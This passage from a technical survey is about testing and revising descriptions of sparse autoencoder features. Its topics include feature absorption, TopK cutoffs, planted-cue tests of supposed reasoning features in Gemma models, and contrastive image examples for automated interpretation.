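*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains some misses by what it named feature absorption, which can occur when one concept implies another. For example, an SAE might have a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for "short". In absorption, the specific feature also represents the fact that "short" starts with S, and the general feature stays off on that word.

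The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose that the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $p$ and "short" by a direction $c$, which are perpendicular and have length 1. On "short", the SAE has to rebuild $p + c$. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, so the total penalty is 2. A single feature with a merged direction does the same work more cheaply:

$$p + c = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

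The fraction is a direction of length 1, so the activation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The result is equally accurate and has a lower penalty. The general feature has to switch off, which a negative encoder weight on $c$ can achieve. If its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - c \cdot x)$, the general feature is 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known concepts. An SAE recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently. When a specific concept occurred only with a more general one, the general concept's feature did not activate wherever the specific concept was present, and the specific feature's direction became a mixture of the two concepts' directions.

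They then found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE. Feature 6510 seems to represent words that start with S (F1 of 0.81), but it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085 activates on that word instead, and also on other forms such as "SHORT". To test whether 1085 also carries the first letter, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of a new word. They measured how strongly the model favored the correct letter over the others.

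Zeroing feature 1085 reduced this preference far more than zeroing any other feature. The researchers then found the direction for S by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the model's activations. After they removed this direction from feature 1085, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect. Feature 1085 had about a fifth as much of the S direction as feature 6510, but it activated about five times as strongly, so its contribution was similar.

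This evidence is stronger than a generated text that fails to activate the feature, because the probe shows that the model represents the first letter of "short" and the experiment identifies the feature that carries that information. The miss therefore comes from how the SAE divides the concept. A narrower description, such as "starts with S, except 'short'", would fit but not explain the exception.

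### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all the main features for the letter stayed off. They counted such a word only if one other feature affected the model's answer clearly more than the rest did and pointed partly in the letter's direction. The absorption rate is the number of words counted divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

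They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. The measured rate is probably too low because the metric leaves out cases where several features absorb the main one together or where the main feature still activates weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already copied the first letter to the token position where it predicts the answer.

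Karvonen and colleagues removed some of these limits. Their score is the share of the letter's direction that comes from absorbing features. If the main feature contributes 1 unit and the absorbing features contribute 3, the score is 0.75. The main feature is still active, so a sensitivity test with a threshold of 0 would not count this as a miss.

On this measure, absorption got worse in six of seven SAE designs as the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. It got only slightly worse in the seventh, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features at the same time. In an earlier version of the benchmark, standard ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After improving how they trained the ReLU SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues found that these had the most. They think the earlier result was due to a large number of features that never activated.

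Absorption could explain part of the drop in sensitivity with width, but probably not all of it. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell in Matryoshka SAEs, where absorption hardly changed. Most direct evidence of absorption comes from features for a word's first letter, because researchers know the right answer for every word, whereas it is harder to show that a feature for "deadlines" should have been active.

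A general feature can also replace specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. Suppose that $k$ of them are present, each active feature costs $\lambda$, and each concept differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. Separate features cost $k\lambda$. The shared direction alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

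$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

In artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. So if a feature for apples stays off on a text about several fruits, a general fruit feature may be active instead.

### Features that narrowly miss the cut

Some misses result simply from how a TopK SAE selects features. It scores every feature on each input, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A small change in wording can therefore switch off a feature near the cutoff, even if that feature's own score hardly changes.

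Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this in GPT-2 with paraphrases that keep a text's meaning. They measured the share of active features that stayed on after paraphrasing, and varied $k$ and the number of features separately. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Changing the number of features changed it by only about 0.02. A larger $k$ admits more features with low scores, and these scores are close together, so the features' ranking easily changes. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% switched off after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

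This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that SAEs with more active features have higher sensitivity. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each whole text before applying the SAE, while Tian and colleagues checked individual tokens. Some features may also respond to wording that a paraphrase changes, and those features should switch off.

For a single miss, the tester can check the feature's score before the cutoff is applied. If the score is just below the cutoff, the feature responded to the text but was displaced by higher-scoring features. If it is far below, competition from other features is an unlikely cause.

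### What to do with a miss

Suppose that the deadline feature stays off on "Applications close at midnight" and on several similar texts. Before calling it insensitive, the tester should rule out the other explanations in this order:

1. **Redraw the examples.** Collect a new set of activating texts from the whole range of activations, with more context on each side. Check that the shortened versions still activate the feature, then generate new texts from them with a lead-in of normal length. If these activate the feature, the original texts were unsuitable.
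2. **Narrow the description.** If the misses share a pattern, such as a clock time, try a description that excludes it and test that description on new texts. A list of exceptions that fits only the texts already seen does not count.
3. **Look for another feature that activates instead.** Many features are active on any text, so a candidate should be active on most of the misses and on few of the texts that activate the deadline feature. Its direction should also overlap with that of the deadline feature. Anthropic found a possible case for brain sciences, a feature that tends to activate very close to the word "brain", often where the original feature is off. If a feature for closing times covers the misses, the SAE represents deadlines with a group of features, and the tester should measure the sensitivity of the group.
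4. **Call the feature insensitive.** Do this only if the misses remain after the other steps, and give the numbers, such as "active on 22 of 40 new texts". The conclusion is about this SAE feature, since the model itself may still represent the deadlines that the feature misses.

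## Trying to refute a description with planted cues and paraphrases

A reader can usually tell at once whether a sentence involves a concept like deadlines. Descriptions such as "reasoning" or "backtracking" are harder to test. Texts that contain reasoning also contain the words people use while they reason, such as "wait" and "first", so a feature that only detects those words will activate on most of these texts. To refute the abstract description, a tester has to separate the concept from its usual words.

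### Words without the concept, and the concept without its words

The tester looks for false alarms by planting words that usually activate the feature in texts that lack the concept. The tester looks for misses by paraphrasing activating texts to remove those words but keep the concept. Unlike the single-element edits described earlier, a paraphrase can change almost every word as long as it keeps the meaning.

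Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give one example of each kind for backtracking, which means giving up a plan and trying another. They appear here with two invented sentences:

| | Backtracking | No backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains "wait"** | "Wait, this road is closed, so we'll take the bridge" | "Please wait by the entrance" |
| **No "wait"** | "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" | "The entrance is on the left" |

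A backtracking feature should activate on the sentences in the left column, and a "wait" feature should activate on those in the top row. The top-left sentence activates both features, and a feature's top activating examples may all be like that sentence.

### A hundred candidates per configuration

Ma, Liang and colleagues (ICML, 2026) ran both halves of the test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Two of them also worked on the earlier paper by Ma and colleagues that used close negative sentences to refute descriptions. They examined a common way of finding "reasoning features", which is to compare activations on reasoning text and ordinary text and pick the features that differ most.

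Their reasoning text came from two collections of chain-of-thought traces, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. One, s1K-1.1, covers 1,000 hard mathematics problems. The other, General Inquiry, covers about 6,000 questions on subjects from science to everyday decisions. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large general collection. The researchers sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and took each feature's maximum activation on each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation:

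$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If a feature averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, $d$ is 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

The top 100 features in each of 22 configurations became the candidates. The 14 main configurations paired each of the two datasets with three layers of Gemma 3 4B, three of Gemma 3 12B and one of a Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Six more used Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, and the other two used different ways of ranking features. The average $d$ in the main configurations ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the candidates tend to activate more strongly on reasoning text.

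The candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, the two datasets' lists of 100 candidates for the same layer shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both datasets, so many candidates probably track something specific to one of them, such as its subject matter or style.

### Planting three words

For each candidate feature, the researchers ranked the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average activation on them. They then planted three of the top ten in ordinary texts. Three tokens are about 5% of a 64-token text. Their eight strategies included putting the tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, inserting sequences of two or three tokens, and adding the words that usually come before a token.

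They compared 500 texts containing planted words with 500 unedited ones, calculated $d$ again and classified each feature by its most effective strategy. Adding up the fourteen main configurations gives these shares of the 1,400 candidates:

| Class | Effect of the best strategy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
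| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

The paper's main result is that 45% to 90% of candidates fall into the first three classes, depending on the configuration. The range in its appendices is wider, from 43% to 96%.

These figures include some very small effects. If activations followed a normal distribution, a text with planted words would have a higher activation than an unedited one 56% of the time at a $d$ of 0.2, barely more than chance, and 71% of the time at 0.8. If we count only the token-driven class, the range is 23% to 66% in the main configurations and no more than 8% in the Gemma 2 models.

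The mean can also make the effect look larger than it is for a typical text. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, planting words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, which closed 94% of the gap to the mean on reasoning text (558). The median rose only from 26 to 69, which closed 36% of the gap to the median on reasoning text (144).

Picking the best of eight strategies should rarely produce a false positive, because with 500 texts in each group, a feature that doesn't respond at all has less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2 on any of them. A bigger weakness is that the researchers compared the planted words only with unedited text. Three out-of-place words may change a feature's activation whatever they are, especially at the start of a text, where language models often produce unusual internal values. In the same layer of Gemma 3 12B, putting the words at the start was the best strategy for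 70% of features.

A better comparison would use irrelevant words of similar length and frequency in the same positions, chosen so that they rarely activate the feature in ordinary text. If $d$ is 0.5 with the favourite words and 0.4 with irrelevant ones, most of the effect comes from disrupting the text, and the feature should not count as token-driven. If $d$ is 0.05 with irrelevant words, the original conclusion stands.

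### Searching for counterexamples with a language model

A context-dependent feature can respond to a specific phrase rather than something abstract. Two of them responded to "First, I need to", which is longer than any sequence Ma, Liang and colleagues planted. To find patterns like this, they used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to examine up to 20 context-dependent features in each configuration.

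Gemini received the tokens that most strongly activate the feature and several reasoning texts that strongly activate it, with the activation at each token. It proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects and wrote ten texts to test it. Five contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrased the activating texts while keeping their reasoning.

The researchers ran these texts through the model and its SAE. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Activations between these thresholds counted as neither. The search ran for up to ten rounds and ended early if it found three false alarms and three misses. Gemini then reviewed the evidence and classified the feature.

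To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to meet three criteria:

- It activates reliably on reasoning text and much less on other text.
- It does not activate on phrases that merely tend to accompany reasoning.
- It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the reasoning.

None of the 248 features from the main configurations met the criteria, and Gemini was highly confident about 236 of them. Nor did any of the 117 further features from the other three models.

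Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B is one of the clearest cases. In one of its top examples, the writer works out how many marbles a girl called Olivia has. Gemini's false alarms included "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." The activation on such texts was about 677, the same as on the reasoning texts. One of the misses solves the same sum but begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally". The feature responds to the opening phrase regardless of what follows.

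Other published counterexamples are less convincing. For feature 14872, one supposed false alarm describes someone deciding whether to put air in a car's tyres. The person plans to look up the recommended pressure and work out which tyre is low, which many readers would call reasoning. For feature 491, one paraphrase is a single sentence about how background information helps AI systems interpret a request. It contains no steps, so it may be correct that the feature stayed off.

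People who don't know the activations should therefore label the texts before anyone counts errors. They should also look for accidental changes in the texts. For three features, the published false alarms have asterisks around many of the planted words. If the tested texts also had asterisks, the formatting could have contributed to the activation.

### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features like 4010. They represent the model's activation on a reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

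$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction for a cue such as "wait", which has the same strength $a$ in every text. The second part, $g$, represents everything that varies between texts, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and $b$ sets its overall size. All the directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has one feature for each. Its activations minimise the squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of their absolute values.

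Because the directions are perpendicular, each activation can be solved for separately. The penalty moves each component towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue is a single large component, so it stays nonzero. The varied part has a fixed total size, so its components shrink as it covers more directions, with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$.

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the penalty subtracts 0.25. The cue feature then has an activation of 0.75. If the varied part covers four directions, a typical component is 0.5, and the SAE keeps about 42% of the varied part's squared size. With 100 directions, a typical component is 0.1, and the SAE keeps only about 0.2%. The theorem gives an upper limit on the expected squared size that the SAE keeps:

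$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

This limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. A second theorem shows that the share of the varied part that a TopK SAE keeps also approaches zero as that number grows. Unlike feature absorption, this effect doesn't require one concept to imply another.

The proof assumes a perfect set of features and the best possible activations. A real SAE has to learn its features, and its encoder only approximates the best activations. The paper presents the theorem as motivation for its experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

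A more important assumption is that the varied part averages to zero, which means that reasoning texts share no direction apart from the cue. If they did share one, it would play the same role in the mathematics as the cue, and the SAE would keep it as long as it was strong enough. The theorem therefore explains what happens if reasoning has no stable direction of its own, but it doesn't show that reasoning lacks one.

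### Finding exceptions and measuring how common they are

Three false alarms and three misses show that exceptions exist, but they don't give an error rate, and neither do near misses found by searching a corpus. For example, a feature might activate on 9,500 of the 10,000 reasoning texts in a corpus and on 100 texts without reasoning, all of which begin with "First, I need to". It would detect 95% of the reasoning texts, and 99% of the texts that activate it would contain reasoning. Gemini might still find three exceptions of each kind within a few rounds, and the feature would then fail in the same way as feature 4010.

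A feature could fail even if its description were correct for most of the texts written to refute it. Ten rounds produce 50 candidate false alarms and 50 candidate misses. If each candidate had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the search would find at least three of each about 79% of the time.

Most of the features did much worse than that. Of the 153 searches for which the researchers report the number of rounds, 75% ended within two rounds, after at most ten candidates of each kind. If the success rate were 10%, fewer than 1% would have ended so soon. If Gemini's texts are valid, these features often fail on texts written to refute them, though such texts may be rare in practice.

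Withstanding every attempt at refutation is also a very high standard for an SAE feature. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny edits, chosen by deliberate search, can manipulate SAE features in most of the settings they tried.

How the researchers chose their candidates also limits the conclusion. Chain-of-thought traces differ from ordinary text in many ways besides reasoning. They often contain first-person statements, plans and mathematical vocabulary, and a feature that responds to any of these could rank in the top 100. A text of 64 tokens, or about 50 words, may contain little more than a statement of a plan, so a feature that responds to several connected steps might have ranked too low to become a candidate.

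The results are strong evidence that this selection method does not reliably find reasoning features, but much weaker evidence that SAEs have none. Ma, Liang and colleagues accept this limit and say reasoning may be spread across many features or represented nonlinearly. They recommend treating a difference between reasoning and ordinary text as a hypothesis to test.

### Features that mix a cue with a concept

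Ma, Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it. Suppose a feature activates at 700 on reasoning text with its cue, 400 on the cue alone and 30 on the reasoning alone. The cue alone counts as a false alarm because 400 is more than half the maximum, and the reasoning alone counts as a miss because 30 is below 5% of it. Yet reasoning adds 300 to the activation when the cue is present.

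To detect such a mixture, the tester should keep the cue in both texts and change only whether the reasoning is present. Feature 4010 shows no sign of a mixture, since its activation was about 677 in both cases. For other features, a search that records only whether an activation crosses the thresholds would miss a difference in activation between the two texts.

A planted cue could also cause the model to represent the concept even though the text doesn't contain it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied how opening tokens affect Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems. The openings that led to the highest accuracy also made the model's activations on the following text more similar to its activations on reasoning documents.

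If "First, I need to" has a similar effect, the model may prepare for step-by-step reasoning before it reads about wiping a table. A feature that represents this preparation would activate, and the tester would record a false alarm. The tester can check for this by measuring the feature later in the text, once it is clear that no reasoning will follow. A feature that activates only at "I", as Gemini concluded 4010 does, could detect the phrase or represent a brief expectation of reasoning, and "reasoning" is a poor description in either case.

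### Replications, rival results and fixed test sets

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reran the selection and injection steps with the released code. For one configuration, it found 46 token-driven, 12 partially token-driven, 21 weakly token-driven and 21 context-dependent features. The published numbers were 46, 12, 19 and 23. The effect sizes also matched for injection but not for the original selection, a mismatch the paper attributes to a difference in normalisation. The agreement makes a coding error or an unlucky sample unlikely, but the rerun used the same comparison with unedited text.

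Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, reached a more favourable conclusion about features they chose with a different method, based on a vocabulary of reasoning words. Amplifying these features raised reasoning benchmark scores by 2.2% and made the traces 20.5% longer. The researchers also report that the features exist only in models with reasoning capabilities.

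Ma, Liang and colleagues argue that a feature for "wait" could produce such effects. Amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then reconsider its answer even if the feature represents only the word. Their small experiment steering three features of Gemma 3 12B did not improve accuracy. Steering one of them lowered it from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This large drop doesn't show what makes the feature activate.

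*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) found that reasoning-related SAE features in different model families tend to activate strongly on many of the same words. This also fits the cue explanation, but a feature for reasoning could peak on these words too, because they often mark the start of a new step. Distinguishing the two explanations requires texts that contain the words without the reasoning, or the reasoning without the words.

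Planted words do not always activate a feature. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) studied features in a Llama model under pressure from a "jury" of other agents, and tested the descriptions of several groups of features on short artificial texts. The wording alone activated only one of four features described as responding to consensus and one of five described as responding to named sources. The paper concludes that these features respond to the full situation. Their descriptions may instead be wrong, so the tester would also need texts that recreate the situation in different words.

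Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of texts, so they could measure error rates as well as find individual exceptions. They studied backtracking, planning, cause and effect, assumptions and generalising from examples. For each kind of reasoning, they used 400 passages to choose a feature and kept 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that it activated on at most 5% of a sample of ordinary documents. They fixed the features and thresholds before having a language model write two new versions of each test passage, one with the reasoning but not the cue words and the other with the cue words but not the reasoning.

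With the cue words removed, features from two ordinary SAEs, which process one token at a time, detected fewer than 5% of the backtracking passages. A feature from a new SAE, trained on the average activation over a span of text, detected 66%. So a feature can pass the test at least most of the time, and this one, from a different kind of SAE, came much closer than those Ma, Liang and colleagues examined.

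The comparison somewhat favours the new SAE. The researchers chose the cue words partly from tokens that activated the ordinary SAEs' features, then removed them from one version and kept them in the other. The new SAE's advantage could therefore be smaller with independently chosen words.

Wang and colleagues also average the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. A feature that always activates or never activates scores 50% on this combined measure. A cue detector should score far below 50%, because it activates on cue-only passages and stays off on cue-free ones. Across the five types of reasoning, the two ordinary SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. Three variants of another new design scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better but still far from reliable detection of reasoning.

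### Running the search on a feature with a known meaning

The 248 failures would be easier to interpret if the researchers had also run their search on features known to represent a concept. Nobody has a confirmed SAE feature for reasoning, but a tester could build a substitute by having people rate how much reasoning each text contains and treating the average rating as an activation. Gemini would receive the texts and numbers in the usual format, with no indication of where the numbers came from.

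If the search also finds three "false alarms" and three "misses" for this substitute, either the criteria are too strict or Gemini's texts don't fit their intended categories. For instance, people might give a high reasoning rating to a text that was meant to contain no reasoning. The tester should also include a simple program that detects "First, I need to" to check that the search rejects an obvious cue detector.

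These two controls would show how much a failure should change the tester's mind. Suppose the search rejects every cue detector. If it also rejects 60% of the substitutes for real concepts, a failure multiplies the odds that a feature is a cue detector by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. If it rejects only 5%, a failure multiplies the odds by 20.

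## Using contrasts to write and revise a description

Contrasting examples can also help in writing a description. Someone who sees a feature activate only on "The report is due on Friday" and "Rent is due on Friday" might describe the feature as "Fridays". Adding "The report was read on Friday", which doesn't activate the feature, rules out that description before testing starts. In experiments, ordinary negatives tend to improve descriptions a little. Close ones have sometimes made them worse, even though the same reasoning suggests they should help more than a text about volcanoes, which rules out nothing.

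### Asking for counterexamples

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to a neuron's description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description using the results. The revised descriptions predicted activations on top and random excerpts better, as measured by simulation scores. But these scores often barely change when a description is too broad, so the revised descriptions may not have marked the neuron's boundary more accurately.

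This step also relies on a model to invent good counterexamples. A year later, EleutherAI warned that models often fail to write negations or texts that almost contain a concept. Its researchers also tried giving extra evidence, such as activation strengths and the tokens that a feature makes more likely, to the version of Llama 3 that wrote the descriptions. Scores did not improve significantly, and the model tended to overthink and write vague descriptions. More evidence can fail to help or even do harm, so it matters which contrasts the model is given.

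### Faces, tissue and satellite images

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of contrast in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They trained SAEs on the activations of image models and had GPT-4.1 name each feature. They used computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck cancer tissue, and satellite images of Europe.

GPT-4.1 saw a group of activating images and usually a second group without the pattern. It had to name the single concept that was present in the first group and missing from the second. The second group came from one of these sources:

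- **Random images** with low activation.
- **Nearest neighbours.** The researchers took an activating image and shifted its internal representation along the feature's direction until the activation fell to a level found in inactive images. They then searched for the real image closest to the result. One version measured closeness between whole representations, the other between the activations of all the features.
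- **Generated counterfactuals.** The researchers shifted a representation both up and down along the feature's direction, and an image generator turned the two versions into a pair of pictures. Ideally, the pair differs only in the concept.

To score a description, GPT-4.1 applied it to up to 100 activating and 100 inactive images that had played no part in writing it. The score is F1, which the published figures suggest is an average over the two classes, so guessing gives about 50. These are the averages when GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions:

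| Images without the pattern | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest by representation | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Nearest by feature activations | 58.6 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random negatives helped on faces and satellite images. On tissue, they gained 0.6 points, less than the 0.9 that Meissen and colleagues consider detectable. Nearest neighbours did worse than random images on all three collections, and worse than showing no negatives. Generated counterfactuals were the best choice on faces and the worst on tissue.

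Other choices mattered at least as much as the negatives. Increasing the number of examples from 1 to 24 raised the score on faces from 48.2 to 60.9. On tissue, the score was 63.6 with only the most strongly activating images and 69.9 with the best wider range. The most strongly activating images can be poor examples of a concept. For instance, a feature for weak tissue staining may activate most strongly on empty slides, which have very little stain.

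### Why glasses are easier than open water

Meissen and colleagues attribute the mixed results for counterfactuals to the kinds of concept in each collection. Many face features represent something local, such as glasses or a hat, that a generator can add or remove without changing the rest of the picture. But many tissue and satellite features describe the whole image, so it's unclear what should replace the water in a satellite image of "open water", for example. It could be farmland, a city or a dry lake bed, and each choice would change nearly everything in the picture.

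This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The tissue images needed a different generator from the other two collections, so that generator's quality could also have affected the results. The counterfactual condition also replaced the real activating images with generated ones, so GPT-4.1 lost the real examples when it gained closer contrasts. A better test would compare local and global features within one collection and show the real activating images in every condition.

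The advantage on faces also depends on the model that writes the descriptions. Those written by Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, scored 66.9 with random negatives, 64.7 with counterfactuals, and 52.9 with no negatives. Including some kind of negative therefore helps more reliably than using counterfactuals instead of random negatives.

The two methods also succeed on different features. Of the 512 face features, 54 scored above 75 only with counterfactuals, 60 only with random images, and 116 with both. Taking the better description for each feature gives an average score of 72.1. This is somewhat too high as an estimate for new images, because it uses the same test images to pick the better description and to score it. Still, writing two descriptions from different contrasts and testing both may work better than looking for one best kind of contrast.

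### When a close contrast misleads

Meissen and colleagues suggest that nearest neighbours did badly because real images that differ only in the relevant concept are rare. The closest face without glasses may also have different hair, lighting and clothes, so GPT-4.1 has to guess which difference matters.

Misses are another possible cause. Suppose that a beard feature doesn't activate on short beards. The non-activating images most similar to its activating ones may then include many short beards, and the prompt labels all of them as lacking the concept. As a result, GPT-4.1 may describe some accidental difference instead of giving the nearly correct answer, "beard". A person could avoid this by looking at the close negatives first and noting in the prompt which ones seem to contain the concept.

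The test may also understate the benefit of close contrasts, because random inactive images, like random texts, rarely show that a description is too broad. "Large full beard" could be more accurate than "beard" and still get almost the same score.

Meissen and colleagues show with a short calculation how a wrong label can score well. Suppose that a share $c$ of the images with the true concept fit the wrong label, and the same share of the images that fit the label have the concept. If the feature detects the true concept with an F1 of $\varphi$, and its errors are unrelated to this overlap, its F1 against the wrong label is about

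$$c\,\varphi.$$

For example, a feature might detect Santa hats with an F1 of 0.95. If 90% of people in Santa hats wear Christmas jumpers and vice versa, the label "Christmas jumper" scores about 0.86. A correct label for a less reliable feature could get the same score.

The researchers also tested their method on directions they trained to detect 14 known attributes of faces. GPT-4.1 described the direction for red lipstick as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the one for dark hair as visible natural hair without head coverings. The descriptions written with random negatives scored 85.2 on average, only 3 points below the correct labels. The test set would need many faces with black lipstick or uncovered blonde hair to expose the errors.

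### Turning a feature down and up

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested descriptions on pairs of much more similar images. They used image models that divide a picture into 256 squares, and trained SAEs on the activations for these squares. Many of the pictures show birds or cars, in which several properties tend to occur in the same place.

Their method changes a feature inside the model and shows the result as a picture. If $h$ is the model's representation of a square, $z$ the feature's activation there and $d$ its direction, the new representation is

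$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,d.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. The researchers apply this scaling only to the squares that account for most of the feature's activation. An image decoder then reconstructs the whole picture, so a viewer can compare versions with the feature turned down and turned up.

In one example, the activating images showed birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could have represented the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or that the bird was flying. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature represented colour.

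The main test used 1,000 features for each of eight combinations of dataset and image model. Each feature had five pairs of test images that were similar overall but activated it very differently. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-Terra saw evidence about the feature and had to choose the image in each pair that activated it more, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a smaller test with 200 features from one bird dataset, the model chose using a one-sentence description written from the same evidence.

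| Evidence | Images shown directly, average of eight settings | Written description, one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| Top and bottom images | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| All three | 72.7% | 67.1% |

Adding bottom images, which have the lowest activations, to the top images helped most. It raised accuracy by about 5 points when the judge saw the images and by 4.4 points when it read a description. Reconstructions added about 1 point or less with images and 1.8 points with a description. With 1,000 test pairs, each figure for written descriptions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.8-point gain could be due to chance.

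Reconstructions did not improve the written descriptions once bottom images were available. Gu and colleagues suggest that a short sentence cannot hold all the information in the images. In the same 200-feature test, the judge was right 72.9% of the time when it saw all three kinds of image, nearly 6 percentage points more than when it read the sentence.

Reconstructions can also be wrong. When the researchers fed the edited pictures back into the model, the feature's activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The other pictures might show a side effect and lead to a worse description. The tester can run this check on every reconstruction and discard those that fail.

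Both image studies find that ordinary inactive images usually help. Neither shows that the closest real images help more, though Gu and colleagues' test pairs would be a good way to test this.

### Agents that test their own descriptions

When the inputs are text, a language model can write a description, invent sentences to test it, see their activations and revise it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds an agent that does this with GPT-5. The agent starts with ten top-activating examples and four possible descriptions. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the description is right, then accepts, rejects or revises the description depending on the result.

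A single well-chosen sentence can show that a plausible description draws the boundary in the wrong place. One feature had the description "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so the agent narrowed the description to "can't". A feature for locks in computer code did not activate on "He turned the lock on the door", so the agent added that ordinary uses of "lock" do not activate it.

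Across 120 features from three models, an average of 30% of the texts written from one-shot descriptions activated the feature, compared with 59% of those written from the agent's descriptions. Accuracy in predicting activations on separate texts rose less, from 64% to 71%. This smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the descriptions improved, because the agent keeps descriptions that lead to activating texts and so selects for a high score on the first measure. A description can also score well on that measure by covering only the cases that most reliably activate the feature.

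*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) reports that a similar agent improved prediction accuracy by 7.7% on SAE features that are hard to interpret. One of these features turned out to activate on tokens that express parallel ideas. Ma and colleagues also improved descriptions by revising them repeatedly, using a tree of possible descriptions and a structured format.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compared each original description of a feature with up to four revisions. For every description, an agent wrote 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It then ranked the descriptions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

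Four of the five descriptions are revisions, so a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. Two of the three results are close to 80%, and the GPT-4o mini result is well below it. A fairer comparison would choose one revision in advance, such as the last, and test it against the original on new texts.

Some revisions were still clear improvements. For example, one feature's original description mentioned expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revisions added that the text was in informal French.

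### "Video" or recorded evidence

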